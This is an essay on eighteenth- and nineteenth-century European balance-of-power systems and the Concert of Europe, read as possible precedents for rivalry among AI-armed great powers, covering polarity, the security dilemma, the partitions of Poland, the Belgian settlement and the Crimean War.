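# Historical balance-of-power systems as precedents for a world of several AI-armed powers

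## Balance of power, polarity and stability: the basic ideas

A balance of power is a distribution of strength among states in which no single state can dominate the rest. The strongest states in Europe, and later in the world, lived under several versions of it from the early eighteenth century to the end of the Cold War. They avoided war with each other in some decades and fought wars that killed millions in others, and historians and political scientists still disagree about why. Their disagreement also matters for the future, because some analysts expect rival great powers whose military strength rests on artificial intelligence. Judging whether the older systems hold lessons for such a world requires a few ideas from the study of international relations and some care in arguing from the past.

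### What "balance of power" means

According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the rival states of late fifteenth-century Italy were the first to really apply the idea of a balance of power. In the following century, Henry VIII of England switched his support between the king of France and the emperor Charles V, depending on which was stronger. When Britain and Spain made peace at Utrecht in July 1713, the negotiators wrote "an equal balance of power" into the treaty as the means to a peaceful Europe.

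The phrase "balance of power" is old but still imprecise. Campbell and Burns observe in *Balance of Power* that it has always served political polemic better than political analysis, mainly because it mixes a description of how strength is distributed with a view of how it ought to be. Separating the phrase's three uses clears up much of the confusion. It can mean a distribution, as when a historian writes that Europe had a balance of power in 1750, or a policy, which may fail, as when a historian writes that Britain pursued the balance of power. People also use it for a supposed tendency of states to combine against any state that grows too strong, and so restore the balance. That is a causal claim, and it may be false. It helps to call this tendency "balancing" and keep "balance of power" for the distribution and the policy.

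In *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave evidence both for and against the idea that states unite against the strongest power. In his account, every leading city in ancient Greece met a coalition, often one that included its former friends. Athens backed Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra, then immediately sided with Sparta. Rome met no such coalition, although Hume thought an attentive observer could see, when Hannibal invaded Italy, that the winner would go on to universal empire. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral until Hannibal was winning and then allied with him, and Rhodes and the Achaean republic later helped Rome against Philip. The only ruler Hume found who understood the principle of balance was Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who sent help to Carthage so that some counterweight to Rome would survive.

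Hume called the balance of power a "maxim", a piece of sensible advice that rulers may or may not follow. Modern theorists have often treated him as an early advocate of a universal, scientific theory of the balance, which Charette (2020), in *David Hume's Balancing Act*, considers a misreading. The Roman case supports Charette. Balancing depends on governments noticing a danger and choosing to act on it, which they sometimes fail to do.

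An even distribution of strength does not guarantee peace either. One school holds that it makes war less likely because nobody can expect an easy victory. Another holds that peace is safer when one side is plainly stronger, because the weaker side is afraid to fight and the stronger side has no need to. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, found that statistical studies had not settled the matter, with some supporting the first view and others the second.

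### Great powers and polarity

A great power is a state strong enough that the others must take it into account in any major war. Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A system with two is bipolar, and one with more than two is multipolar. A multipolar system with exactly three is also called tripolar. The Cold War system was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union as its great powers. Eighteenth-century Europe was multipolar, with Austria, France, Great Britain, Prussia and Russia.

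The number of powers matters because it changes how states balance against each other. Two rivals do so mostly by building up their own strength. With five powers, according to EHNE, the balance came to depend on combinations of alliances. A state could then suddenly become much less safe because an ally had changed sides, even if no state had enlarged its army.

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of tripolar systems, counts China, Russia and the United States as today's three great powers. It looks first at existing military capability and treats population and wealth as latent strength, which a state can turn into armed force. It concedes that many scholars would disagree, including those who see only one great power, largely because of the American lead in technology. The same dispute applies to AI. By the study's measure, a national lead in AI is latent strength until the country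 turns it into military capability, so a country could have the best models in the world and still be no stronger in a war next month.

### The security dilemma

Suppose two states face each other across a river, and neither wants the other's land. The western state fears raids and moves ten brigades to the bridges. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the brigades will guard the bridges or cross them, so it sends twelve. The western government now faces a larger force than before and has to decide whether to send more brigades. Both states have spent money on deployments that left them less safe.

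This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. It can arise even when, as in the example, no state is an aggressor. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment, argues that the dilemma is important because it explains how states with compatible goals can still end up competing and even at war.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in 1978, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, and asked when it becomes less severe. Part of his answer uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the river example, using invented numbers, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both reinforce. If only one reinforces, it gets 4 and the other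 gets 0. Each state gains by reinforcing whether its neighbour holds back (4 against 3) or reinforces (1 against 0), so both reinforce and get 1 when they could have had 3.

Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when each side gains little by exploiting the other, loses little by being exploited, and expects the other to cooperate. Suppose the neighbour has fortified its bank, so that reinforcing alone brings only 2. A state that expects restraint now does best by showing restraint itself, which brings 3, but a state that expects its neighbour to reinforce will still reinforce.

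Jervis also argues that the dilemma depends on weapons, and that it eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. If the western state had mined its own bridges, it would have been safer from raids and its neighbour would have had nothing new to fear.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma comes and goes in this way, arguing that great powers are always under it and that it almost invariably drives them to compete, whatever the state of military technology. If so, finding out whether AI favours the attacker or the defender would tell us little about whether the great powers will compete, whereas on Jervis's view it could matter a great deal. But even permanent competition can be mild or fierce. The European monarchies that had fought each other repeatedly before 1815 held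 regular conferences afterwards, and a theory that they were competing throughout would still have to explain the change. Jervis's conditions may not explain it either, but they give historians something to look for.

### Peace and survival

People may mean quite different things when they call a system of states stable. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), combine several in one definition: a stable system keeps its essential character, no state becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, as happened in eighteenth-century Europe. "Stability" is clearer if it refers only to the absence of war between great powers, with the survival of those powers measured separately.

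The eighteenth century did badly on the measure of peace. Hume, writing in the middle of it, described a series of British wars with France that he dated as ending in 1697, 1712 and 1748. He thought Britain had prolonged all of them, since the terms of 1697 had been available in 1692 and those of 1748 in 1743. War was also a tool of the system because, as Campbell and Burns note, states sometimes had to fight to restore the balance.

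The century did much better when measured by survival, since all five great powers still existed at its end. Napoleon broke this pattern by reducing Prussia and Austria to near-vassals, and the victors of 1815 saw that as the danger to guard against. According to EHNE, each power kept the right to go to war for its own interests, but together they wanted to prevent a general war and the destruction of any major power.

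One historian can say that the eighteenth-century balance worked and another that it failed, and both can be right if the first judges it by whether states survived and the second by whether they avoided war. These two measures are now more closely linked. A system with frequent wars could still preserve its members because a great power could lose a war and recover. States with large nuclear arsenals cannot count on recovering from a war with each other.

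### What an AI-armed power would be

An AI-armed power would be a great power whose military strength depends heavily on advanced AI systems. Using AI is not enough, since armed forces already use it for planning and targeting. As a rough test, a state is not yet an AI-armed power if rival governments would barely revise their estimate of its strength after all its AI systems stopped working.

By that test there may be none so far. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) judged in February that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power. They thought that either the models were not capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use their output on a large scale. An AI company generally has more reason to talk up the importance of its products than to play it down, so the judgement deserves some weight,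 although models have improved since. None of the senior security officials and experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt able to predict what would come next. One of them, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, thought the military effect would depend less on the technology than on how well armed forces absorbed it.

It is also a guess that there will be several AI-armed powers. Only a few countries now produce the most advanced models, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that the eventual number could depend on cost. If the important capabilities need far more resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, making the world bipolar. If they are cheap, even small groups might develop destabilising weapons, and counting great powers would miss much of the danger. A world of several AI-armed powers lies somewhere between these outcomes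 and is reasonable to plan for.

### How to test a precedent

A historical precedent is of little use unless we can say what would make it fail to apply. To do that, we need to identify the mechanism that preserved peace or led to war and the conditions it depended on, then check whether those conditions hold now.

A coalition against the strongest state works only if other governments see who is pulling ahead in time to respond, prefer opposing that state to joining it for a share of the spoils, and are strong enough together to counter it. In Hume's account of Rome, the danger was visible, but the coalition did not form because rulers such as Philip preferred a short-term gain. With AI, the danger may not be visible, because, as Pruet and colleagues point out, a rival may find it essentially impossible to observe advances made within a small data centre from outside. If so, AI could remove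 a condition that held even in the Roman case, one of the worst failures of balancing.

Critics doubt that we can learn much from this sort of reasoning, and they have objected most strongly to comparisons with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and gathered the objections to them. Critics consider the similarities superficial, although both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Much of AI is software, which is hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. And there is no agreement about AI's risks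 like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

Selecting precedents is also a problem. Nuclear history is long enough to supply a precedent for almost anything, and the works in the review pick different parts of it: the physicists' early warnings, the failed plans for international control, and the later arms treaties. The Cold War also happened only once, and nobody can rerun it to find out how much of the outcome was luck. Pruet and colleagues, who regard its early years as perhaps the closest parallel to the present, think luck played a large part.

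General-purpose technologies have upset the balance of power before, so the objection that AI is not a weapon is weaker when applied to this longer history. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, built for commercial navigation, which let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. According to EHNE, industrialisation in the 1860s turned Prussia from the weakest of the great powers into the state that unified Germany. The European system coped with some changes of this sort much better than others.

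Hatz replies more broadly that many uses of an analogy do not require the two things to be alike. A comparison can supply concepts, such as deterrence, or show what is unlikely to work. It can also make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, though that does not show they would succeed.

Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, nations would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, on the same account, because by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This comparison suggests a testable hypothesis that rivals will not agree to joint limits on AI while those limits would freeze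 one side's lead. Agreements in which lagging states accepted such a freeze would be evidence against it.

The review is weaker as evidence that the nuclear analogy is useful overall. Hatz included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history and excluded those that made no recommendations for AI, so most of the authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making. Even so, many of them reported a poor fit. The most popular proposal, an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, drew heavy criticism from those who examined it, partly because the agency's inspectors deal with physical material, while much of AI is code that changes quickly. Some looked instead to the specialised chips that AI runs on, which inspectors might be able to count.

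## Shifting alliances and limited wars in eighteenth-century Europe

The Peace of Utrecht ended a war over an inheritance. Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700 and left his whole empire, including much of Italy and most of what is now Belgium, to a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Britain, the Dutch Republic and Austria went to war to keep France and Spain apart, and backed an Austrian archduke for the Spanish throne. In 1711 the archduke inherited Austria when his brother died, so a complete victory would have put Spain and Austria under one ruler. Britain did not want that any more than it wanted Spain tied to France, so it stopped backing the archduke and made peace with France.

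The settlement of 1713 and 1714 gave something to almost everyone. The French prince kept Spain and its colonies but renounced the French throne. Austria received the Spanish Netherlands and most of Spain's lands in Italy, the duke of Savoy received Sicily, and Britain took Gibraltar, Minorca and several French possessions in North America.

The powers repeated much the same pattern until 1792. When one state grew, or looked about to grow, others changed partners to stop it. They fought over particular provinces, and a treaty then restored the equilibrium by compensating the parties with territory that often had little to do with the quarrel. In 1733 France went to war over who should be king of Poland, and its candidate lost. He received the duchy of Lorraine instead, which was to pass to France when he died. The duke of Lorraine got Tuscany, and a Spanish prince took Naples and Sicily from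 Austria, which got Parma in return.

Hume approved of the balance of power as a principle but thought Britain applied it badly. Britain opposed France so reliably, he complained, that its allies counted British strength as their own and turned down reasonable terms. He blamed a vote in the House of Commons for making Maria Theresa of Austria inflexible and preventing a settlement with Prussia that would have brought peace at once. He also feared that the British would one day tire of these excesses and stop caring what happened in Europe, as the Athenians had stopped caring about Greece.

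### Kaplan's rules

In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the political scientist Morton Kaplan reduced the logic of a balancing system to six rules for its great powers. In paraphrase:

1. Grow stronger, by negotiation if possible.
2. Fight rather than miss a chance to grow stronger.
3. Stop fighting rather than destroy another great power.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that is coming to dominate the rest.
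5. Oppose anyone who wants to place the states under a higher authority.
6. Accept a defeated great power back as a partner, or promote a lesser state to replace it.

The first two rules make every great power an opportunist, so a system that follows them will have many wars. The third, fourth and sixth keep those wars from destroying the system. However, they protect only the great powers and do not require restraint toward small states.

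In Kaplan's model, the system needs at least five great powers and a steady turnover of short-term alliances. If something keeps interfering with that turnover, other features of the system will also change, such as the number of great powers or the limits on their war aims. But in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (1961), Kaplan admitted that nobody had yet derived these results from a formal game. He also warned that terms such as "limited objective" were vague enough to make the theory fit almost any facts. The rules work best as a checklist for reading the cases, and the powers broke some of them.

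### Silesia and the reversal of alliances

The emperor Charles VI spent years collecting foreign promises to let his daughter Maria Theresa inherit Austria. He died in October 1740, and in December Frederick II of Prussia, king for less than seven months, invaded Silesia, one of her richest provinces. Gaining Silesia increased Prussia's population by about half.

Kaplan's fourth rule did not yet require anyone to stop Frederick, since Prussia was still the weakest of the great powers. The war followed the second rule more closely. France, Spain, Bavaria and Saxony joined the attack on Austria hoping for a share of its territory, while Britain and the Dutch supported Maria Theresa, mainly out of fear of France. Frederick made a separate peace in 1742, returned to the war in 1744 when Austria seemed to be recovering, and left it again in 1745. Each time he made peace, he kept Silesia and left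 his French allies to fight on.

The Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle (1748) confirmed Prussia's hold on Silesia and returned most other conquests. Hardly anyone wanted to keep the settlement, although it looks like a textbook restoration of equilibrium. *The eighteenth century international system* (Sofka, 2001) recounts that Parisians began to call things "as stupid as the peace", and that fighting between the British and French resumed in the Ohio Valley and the Caribbean almost at once.

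Austria responded to the loss of Silesia by changing allies in 1756. Its chief minister, Kaunitz, had decided that Prussia was now a worse enemy than France. In January Britain, Austria's old ally, signed an agreement with Prussia to protect Hanover, the German homeland of the British king. The French saw this as a betrayal by their Prussian ally, and in May they allied with Austria, their main continental rival for more than two centuries. Russia also sided with Austria.

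Frederick saw the coalition forming and attacked first, invading Saxony in August. This was a preventive war, one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The realignment was meant to counter Prussia's rise, but it first convinced Frederick that he had to fight immediately.

The stakes in the Seven Years' War that followed were very large. According to Sofka, Kaunitz wanted to recover Silesia and also break up the Prussian state, and the breakup would have violated Kaplan's third rule. Prussia survived with the help of British subsidies and its enemies' poor coordination. It was also lucky that the Russian empress Elizabeth died in January 1762 and that her successor, an admirer of Frederick, made peace.

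Estimates of the military and civilian dead in the Seven Years' War centre on about a million. Frederick put Prussia's military dead at 180,000, from a prewar population of little more than four million. The treaty of 1763 restored the prewar borders in Germany. Overseas, Britain took Canada from France and Florida from Spain, and France gave Spain Louisiana as compensation.

### The partitions of Poland

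Poland was large but militarily weak, and the great powers used its territory to compensate each other. The Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia in 1768, and Catherine II's armies won a series of victories over the next two years. Austria and Prussia did not want Russia to dominate the Balkans and the Black Sea. In 1771 Frederick II of Prussia proposed that Russia take territory in Poland instead and that Prussia take a share too. Sofka describes this as a fallback for Catherine, who wanted more but did not want to fight the Ottomans and a German power at the same time. Austria reluctantly joined, and in 1772 the three powers took nearly a third of Poland.

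Russia and Prussia helped themselves again in 1793, while Austria was busy fighting France. After a Polish uprising, all three divided what was left in 1795. These are the approximate areas each took, in thousands of square kilometres:

| Year | Russia | Prussia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 92 | 36 | 83 |
| 1793 | 250 | 58 | none |
| 1795 | 120 | 48 | 47 |
| Share of the whole | 63% | 19% | 18% |

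Powers could accept territories of different sizes as equal compensation. Austria, Prussia and Russia could agree on their shares of Poland in 1772 partly because they valued different things. Austria's share was slightly smaller than Russia's but held about twice as many people. Prussia's was the smallest, but it connected Brandenburg to East Prussia across what had been Polish land.

In 1773 the French foreign minister proposed that France and Britain act together to restrain Russia. George III liked the idea at first, but his ministers turned it down. Britain had come out of the Seven Years' War with enormous debts, trouble in its American colonies and no allies on the continent. Hume's fear of British indifference had partly come true, though for more practical reasons than he gave.

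The eighteenth-century balance of power preserved only its strong members. The first partition of Poland helped to prevent a war between two great powers, Russia and Austria, but it did so by taking territory from Poland, which had ceased to exist by 1795.

### Why most wars stayed limited

According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the tactics of the period required long drilling, which made soldiers expensive, so generals seldom risked a large battle. Commanders also expected men sent out in small parties to desert. Armies therefore could not safely send men out to find food, so they depended on depots and slow wagon trains and could not go far from them.

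Governments also ran out of money. According to a calculation that Sofka quotes, Britain spent an average of 67 per cent of its budget on the military in its years of war with France between 1689 and 1793, or between 75 and 85 per cent including interest on its debts. Britain was unusually good at borrowing, whereas the French monarchy had to fund its wars through a tax system that protected the nobility and clergy.

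The third reason wars stayed limited was that rulers usually fought over a particular province or throne they claimed by inheritance, which gave them a definite goal and a point at which to stop. A king who hoped to tax a province also had little interest in ruining it. But dynastic claims also made wars frequent, because the death of any ruler without a clear heir could start one. Disputed successions led to fighting in 1733, 1740 and 1778.

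The war of 1778 is the best example of a limited war. After Bavaria's ruler died, Austria tried to take part of Bavaria, and Prussia objected. Both sent out large armies, but neither wanted to lose them so soon after the Seven Years' War, and they manoeuvred for months without a major battle. In 1779 Russia helped mediate a treaty that gave Austria a small strip of Bavaria and recognised Prussia's claims to two other German territories.

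The Seven Years' War fits the description of a limited war much less well. Austria's aims were nearly unlimited, as were Britain's in North America, and about a million people died. Only the result in Europe was limited. All five great powers survived and the German borders did not change, partly because a Russian empress died. Eighteenth-century governments were often unable to make wars decisive, even when they tried hard, as they did in 1756, so the limited result does not show that they knew how to keep wars small.

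### Did balancing restrain war or cause it?

Edward Gulick gave the favourable account in *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955). He thought the balance was meant to preserve independent states, and that peace was at most a secondary benefit. Statesmen had to watch each other's strength, join coalitions against any state that threatened the rest, and fight if necessary. They also had to be moderate, compensating each other for gains and leaving a beaten enemy strong enough to help maintain the balance later. In this view, war did not prove that the system had failed. Gulick's account explains the treatment of the great powers at Utrecht fairly well, but it does not easily explain Poland, where compensation destroyed an independent state.

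The historian Paul Schroeder, in *The 19th-Century International System* (1986), blames the system itself. He points out that many leaders after 1713 badly wanted a lasting peace and worked hard for it. Britain and France tried to avoid war with each other in 1739–41 and again in 1754–56, and failed the second time after only a few years of peace. Charles VI's campaign to secure his daughter's inheritance came to nothing. Schroeder argues that leaders after 1815 were no more peace-loving but got far better results because they worked under different rules.

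Balancing could produce war in several ways. Governments could justify attacking a rival by claiming that weakening it would restore the equilibrium. When one state gained, all the others could claim compensation. Alliances also did little to restrain their members. *International Politics, Peace, and War, 1815-1914* describes eighteenth-century alliances as mainly tools for power, security and concrete advantages, whereas later ones often served to hold allies back. France's alliance with Prussia in the 1740s, for example, helped Frederick take Silesia but gave France no control over him.

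The Anglo-French alliance of 1716 to 1731 is a partial exception. The two strongest rivals in Europe cooperated for fifteen years because both had insecure thrones and neither was in a position to fight a war. Peace was possible under the old rules when domestic politics favoured it. Once the two governments felt safer, little held the alliance together, which tends to support Schroeder's argument. Swanson (2014) also qualifies that argument, contending that Austria had already learned restraint, reciprocity and long-sighted collective security from its eighteenth-century troubles. If so, the rules may have begun to change earlier, at least in Vienna.

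Sofka argues that all five great powers wanted to dominate and were not balancing at all. He calls their diplomats "frustrated Napoleons" who lacked the money to carry out their plans. A rough balance sometimes resulted, but nobody had aimed at it. He has plenty of evidence for the ambitions. One British merchant said of the French that "our trade will only improve by the total extinction of theirs", and Catherine remarked in 1794 that whoever gains nothing loses.

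This evidence weakens Gulick's version of balance-of-power theory more than Kaplan's. Gulick's version depends on statesmen believing in moderation, while Kaplan's first two rules already assume that every state seeks gain. Sofka also overstates the role of money. Catherine settled for part of Poland because she feared a second war against a German power, and balance-of-power theory predicts that fear of rivals' reactions will restrain states in this way. Ambition was widespread, but both lack of money and opposition from rivals limited it. The French Revolution soon showed what could happen when one state escaped the financial limits.

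### Mass conscription from 1793

In February 1793 the new French Republic, at war with most of its neighbours, called up 300,000 men. In August it declared the *levée en masse*, a mobilisation of the whole population in which unmarried men between 18 and 25 were called up first. By the following year France had roughly 750,000 soldiers, whereas Prussia had entered the Seven Years' War with about 150,000.

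Conscription removed the old limits on war. Generals could replace their losses with the next year's recruits, so they were freer to seek battle. French armies carried fewer supplies and took more from the country they marched through, which let them move faster and farther. Hume had expected any state that conquered too widely to collapse because it would depend on mercenaries with no loyalty to it. France now had an army of citizens, although it also relied increasingly on foreign troops as its empire grew.

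Sofka attributes the change to conscription and a new tax system, which gave Napoleon means that Louis XV could not have imagined. He thinks the aims hardly changed, although historians have often argued that the Revolution's ideology replaced modest aims with boundless ones. The fate of Prussia supports him. Austria, France and Russia together failed to dismember it in seven years of fighting, but in 1806 Napoleon destroyed most of its army in about a month, and the next year he took roughly half its territory. The French also had better organisation and promoted more officers on merit, but these too were changes in means rather than aims.

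The other powers did try to balance against France. Saylor Academy's *The European Powers During the Napoleonic Wars* counts six coalitions against France and finds that, except from 1792 to 1794, alliances largely continued earlier patterns. That continuity was part of the problem, because Prussia made a separate peace in 1795 and Austria in 1797, as Frederick had in the 1740s, and France could deal with its enemies one at a time. The powers finally won after Prussia built its own mass army and the main allies promised each other in 1814 not to make peace separately.

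### The conditions

The eighteenth-century system depended on states having forces of comparable quality. Armies used similar muskets, drill and supply methods, so a state facing a stronger enemy could usually hold out until allies arrived or the enemy's money ran low. Balancing by alliance requires that time, because a coalition that takes a year to assemble cannot help a state that can be defeated in a month, as Prussia was in 1806.

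Settlements also depended on gains that the powers could divide. A province came with land, people and taxes, and negotiators could make it larger or smaller until everyone was satisfied. When governments thought a gain could not be divided, as Britain and France did with overseas trade, their settlements broke down quickly. With military AI, states could in principle share out computer chips or data centres much as they once shared out provinces, but no treaty could compensate a state for a rival's ability to disarm it.

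The balance of power depended on states being free to change allies. The reversal of 1756 was possible because religion, ideology and old hatreds mattered less than interest, and because a state that changed allies kept its army's weapons and training. If a country's forces came to depend on an ally's AI models and chips, the country could lose much of its strength by leaving the alliance. Several nominally independent powers might then behave like two fixed blocs.

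Finally, the balance depended on slow military change. The armies of 1756 fought much like those of 1713, so governments could judge a rival by counting its soldiers and revenue, and could copy most improvements before they decided a war. Revolutionary France then multiplied its forces in little more than a year, and its rivals needed about two decades to catch up. They knew early on what France had done, but copying it meant arming their own subjects, which kings who had just watched a revolution were afraid to do.

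## The Concert of Europe: how great powers settled disputes by conference

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their coalition in November 1815 as the Quadruple Alliance, mainly to contain France. They added a clause promising to meet periodically in peacetime to discuss their common interests and ways of keeping the peace. *Concert of Europe*, an encyclopedia article, calls this clause "little more than a pious exhortation". The clause set up no permanent staff or voting procedure.

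A concert is an arrangement in which great powers settle disputes by regular consultation and accept limits on acting alone. Under the Concert of Europe, the great powers fought no war with each other from 1815 until 1854, although several of their disputes could easily have started one.

### The settlement of 1815

The victors nearly went to war with each other over how to redraw Europe's borders at the Congress of Vienna. Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a defensive alliance against them. By then Tsar Alexander I had what he wanted in Poland, so he gave Prussia only weak support, and Prussia settled for half of Saxony.

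They also surrounded France with stronger neighbours. They joined Belgium to the Dutch in a single kingdom, moved Prussia onto the Rhine, enlarged Sardinia, declared Switzerland neutral and gave Austria much of northern Italy. A French attack to the east would almost immediately threaten the interests of at least one great power.

According to Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, the central rule was that no great power could move a border without the others' consent, or at least without consulting them. But no treaty obliged anyone to defend the borders. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, quotes a British memorandum of 1818 that said states could resist a breach "if they shall think fit" and left enforcement to whichever of them felt injured.

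The powers met at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, ended their occupation of France and admitted it to their meetings. Including France made sense because, if left out, it would have resented the settlement and had good reason to wreck it. As a hedge, the powers also secretly renewed their alliance against France.

The same thinking produced a habit of not humiliating a great power. The historian Richard Elrod, whom Lascurettes cites, noted that the great powers did not invite a lesser state to a conference if it was an enemy of one of the great powers. Müller (2019) points out in *The Concert of Europe* that the great powers also had no veto. A power that disliked a decision, but not enough to fight over it, could stay out and let the others go ahead.

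Lascurettes counts 26 meetings, fewer than ten of which were congresses of rulers or foreign ministers. Ambassadors handled the rest, including the longest and probably most successful one.

### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The Belgians rose against their Dutch king, William I, in August 1830 and declared independence in October. Their revolt threatened to break the northern part of the barrier around France, weeks after a revolution in Paris had put Louis-Philippe on the French throne. William asked the other powers for help.

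Tsar Nicholas I of Russia was eager to put down the Belgian revolt against the Dutch king, a fellow monarch, and began to mobilise. But his army could reach Belgium only through Prussia, and France had warned that it would resist any intervention. The Prussian foreign minister told the Dutch that his country could not take on France and four million Belgians alone, according to *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (Rendall, 2006). In late November a revolt in Poland diverted the Russian army. France might have liked to annex part of Belgium, but its government expected that doing so would mean war with all the other powers.

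Representatives of the five powers met in London in November 1830 and called for an armistice. In December they accepted that Belgium would separate from the Netherlands. In January 1831 they declared Belgium permanently neutral and promised that none of them would seek territory, exclusive influence or "isolated advantages" from the arrangement. Jervis (1985) notes in *From Balance to Concert* that the powers put similar promises into many of their treaties in this period.

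The main problem was that William could no longer hold Belgium and the other powers would not let France have it. Neutrality solved this, because a neutral Belgium with five guarantors would keep France out about as well as the old kingdom had.

The French promise was soon tested when the Belgians offered their throne to Louis-Philippe's second son. Louis-Philippe turned it down. The Belgians then chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince and the widower of a British princess. Leopold later married one of Louis-Philippe's daughters.

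In August 1831 William attacked and quickly routed the Belgian army. French troops marched in to stop him without waiting for the other powers, which approved the intervention on condition that the French leave once they had finished. France first tried to get a small piece of territory, but settled for the demolition of several border forts when Britain objected.

The conference then drew up a new treaty with better terms for the Dutch. Belgium accepted it, but William refused and kept his garrison in Antwerp. In late 1832 a French army besieged the garrison while the British navy blockaded Dutch ports. Austria, Prussia and Russia disliked the operation and took no part, but did not try to stop it. The garrison surrendered in December, and the French went home within days.

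William held out until 1838. Under the final treaties of April 1839, Belgium gave up half of Luxembourg and part of Limburg, and the five powers guaranteed its neutrality. Belgium had governed most of this territory since the revolt.

The Belgian settlement took more than eight years and two French military interventions, but no great power fought another. It helped that armies mobilized slowly. Russian officials did not expect their troops to be ready until the end of 1830, and by then the conference had accepted Belgian independence in principle. Compliance was also easy to check, since anyone could see whether the French army had left.

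### Revolutions and the Greek revolt

The powers found it much harder to agree about revolutions than about borders. In 1820 rebels forced the kings of Spain and Naples to accept constitutions. At a congress in Troppau that year, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that any state whose revolution threatened others would lose its place in the European alliance, and that they would bring it back into the alliance by force if necessary.

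The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, rejected this as a general rule. He did not mind Austria suppressing the revolution in Naples in 1821, which he considered part of Austria's sphere. But at the Congress of Verona in 1822, Britain objected when the continental powers backed a French invasion of Spain. Castlereagh's successor, George Canning, was pleased to see the alliance split, reportedly saying "Every nation for itself and God for us all!"

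All five powers took part in the later Belgian settlement, although rulers and foreign ministers had largely stopped meeting by then and some historians think the Concert had already ended. The powers seem to have agreed to differ about revolutions while still cooperating to avoid war with each other.

The Greek revolt against the Ottoman Empire, which began in 1821, strained the system in another way. Russia had its own quarrels with the Ottomans, and the other powers feared it would use the revolt to take territory. Alexander prepared for war but held back. After he died in 1825, his successor Nicholas was readier to act alone, so Britain joined him, hoping to restrain him.

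In 1827 Britain, France and Russia agreed to make the Ottomans grant Greece self-government, and each renounced any special gains. Their combined fleet then destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino, though none of the three governments had planned the battle. Russia and the Ottomans went to war the following year, and by the summer of 1829 Russian troops were approaching Constantinople, but they stopped short of the city. Russia took some territory in the peace, mainly on its Asian frontier, and in 1830 Greece became an independent state. Austria and Prussia had stayed out of the 1827 agreement, so at most three powers acted in concert.

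### The Crimean War

The Vienna settlement did not cover the Ottoman Empire, as Alexander had pointed out in 1821. In 1853, after a quarrel over Christian holy places in Palestine, Nicholas demanded the right to protect the empire's Orthodox Christians. The sultan refused, and in July Russian troops occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube, in what is now Romania.

The other four powers drafted a compromise in Vienna. Russia accepted it, but the sultan wanted changes that Russia would not allow. The Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France joined them in March 1854.

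The powers had consulted each other and still ended up at war. The British politician John Bright blamed his own government, arguing that its unconditional support had encouraged the Ottomans to refuse concessions. Skidelsky (2023), in *Peacekeeping, Past and Present*, considers this one of the main lessons of the period. The comparison with Belgium supports Bright. In 1831 and 1832 the powers were willing to impose terms on the weaker parties, including a king whom three of them favoured, but in 1853 nobody forced the sultan to accept the compromise.

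Müller sees the war as two members of the Concert punishing a third for breaking its rules. He may be right about their motive, but a rule against war between great powers is weak if enforcing it requires such a war.

Slantchev puts more blame on the French emperor, Napoleon III, who wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815 and needed Russia to stop defending it. Russia did stop after the peace of 1856 barred its warships from the Black Sea, and it began to want changes too.

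Slantchev shows the effect by comparing two crises over Schleswig and Holstein, duchies under the Danish king. Prussia sent troops to support a German revolt there in 1848, and Russia, with British and French backing, pressed Prussia into an armistice. In 1864 Prussia invaded again, this time with Austria, and Russia did not stop it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Prussia's alliance with Austria and its bolder chief minister, Bismarck, could also explain the different outcome. Prussia went on to defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

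Müller thinks the Concert survived all this and lasted until 1914. He points out that its members met most often between 1849 and 1869, a period that included several great-power wars. Governments probably met more because the danger was greater, so frequent meetings are a poor measure of whether a concert is working.

### Why the peace lasted

Schroeder attributes the peace to new rules, by which he means shared ideas about each power's rights and duties. He thinks statesmen learned these from the Napoleonic Wars. Jennifer Mitzen's book *Power in Concert* suggests how such ideas could affect behaviour. Once governments have justified their policies to each other in a forum, others expect them to act consistently, and they feel less free to depart from those policies.

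Jervis argues that the war made competition look much worse than cooperation to the victors. After a long struggle against a state that had nearly dominated Europe, they feared another war and revolution, and they expected the defeated state to exploit any quarrel between them. They also had less to gain from cheating, because the other powers were likely to support the victim.

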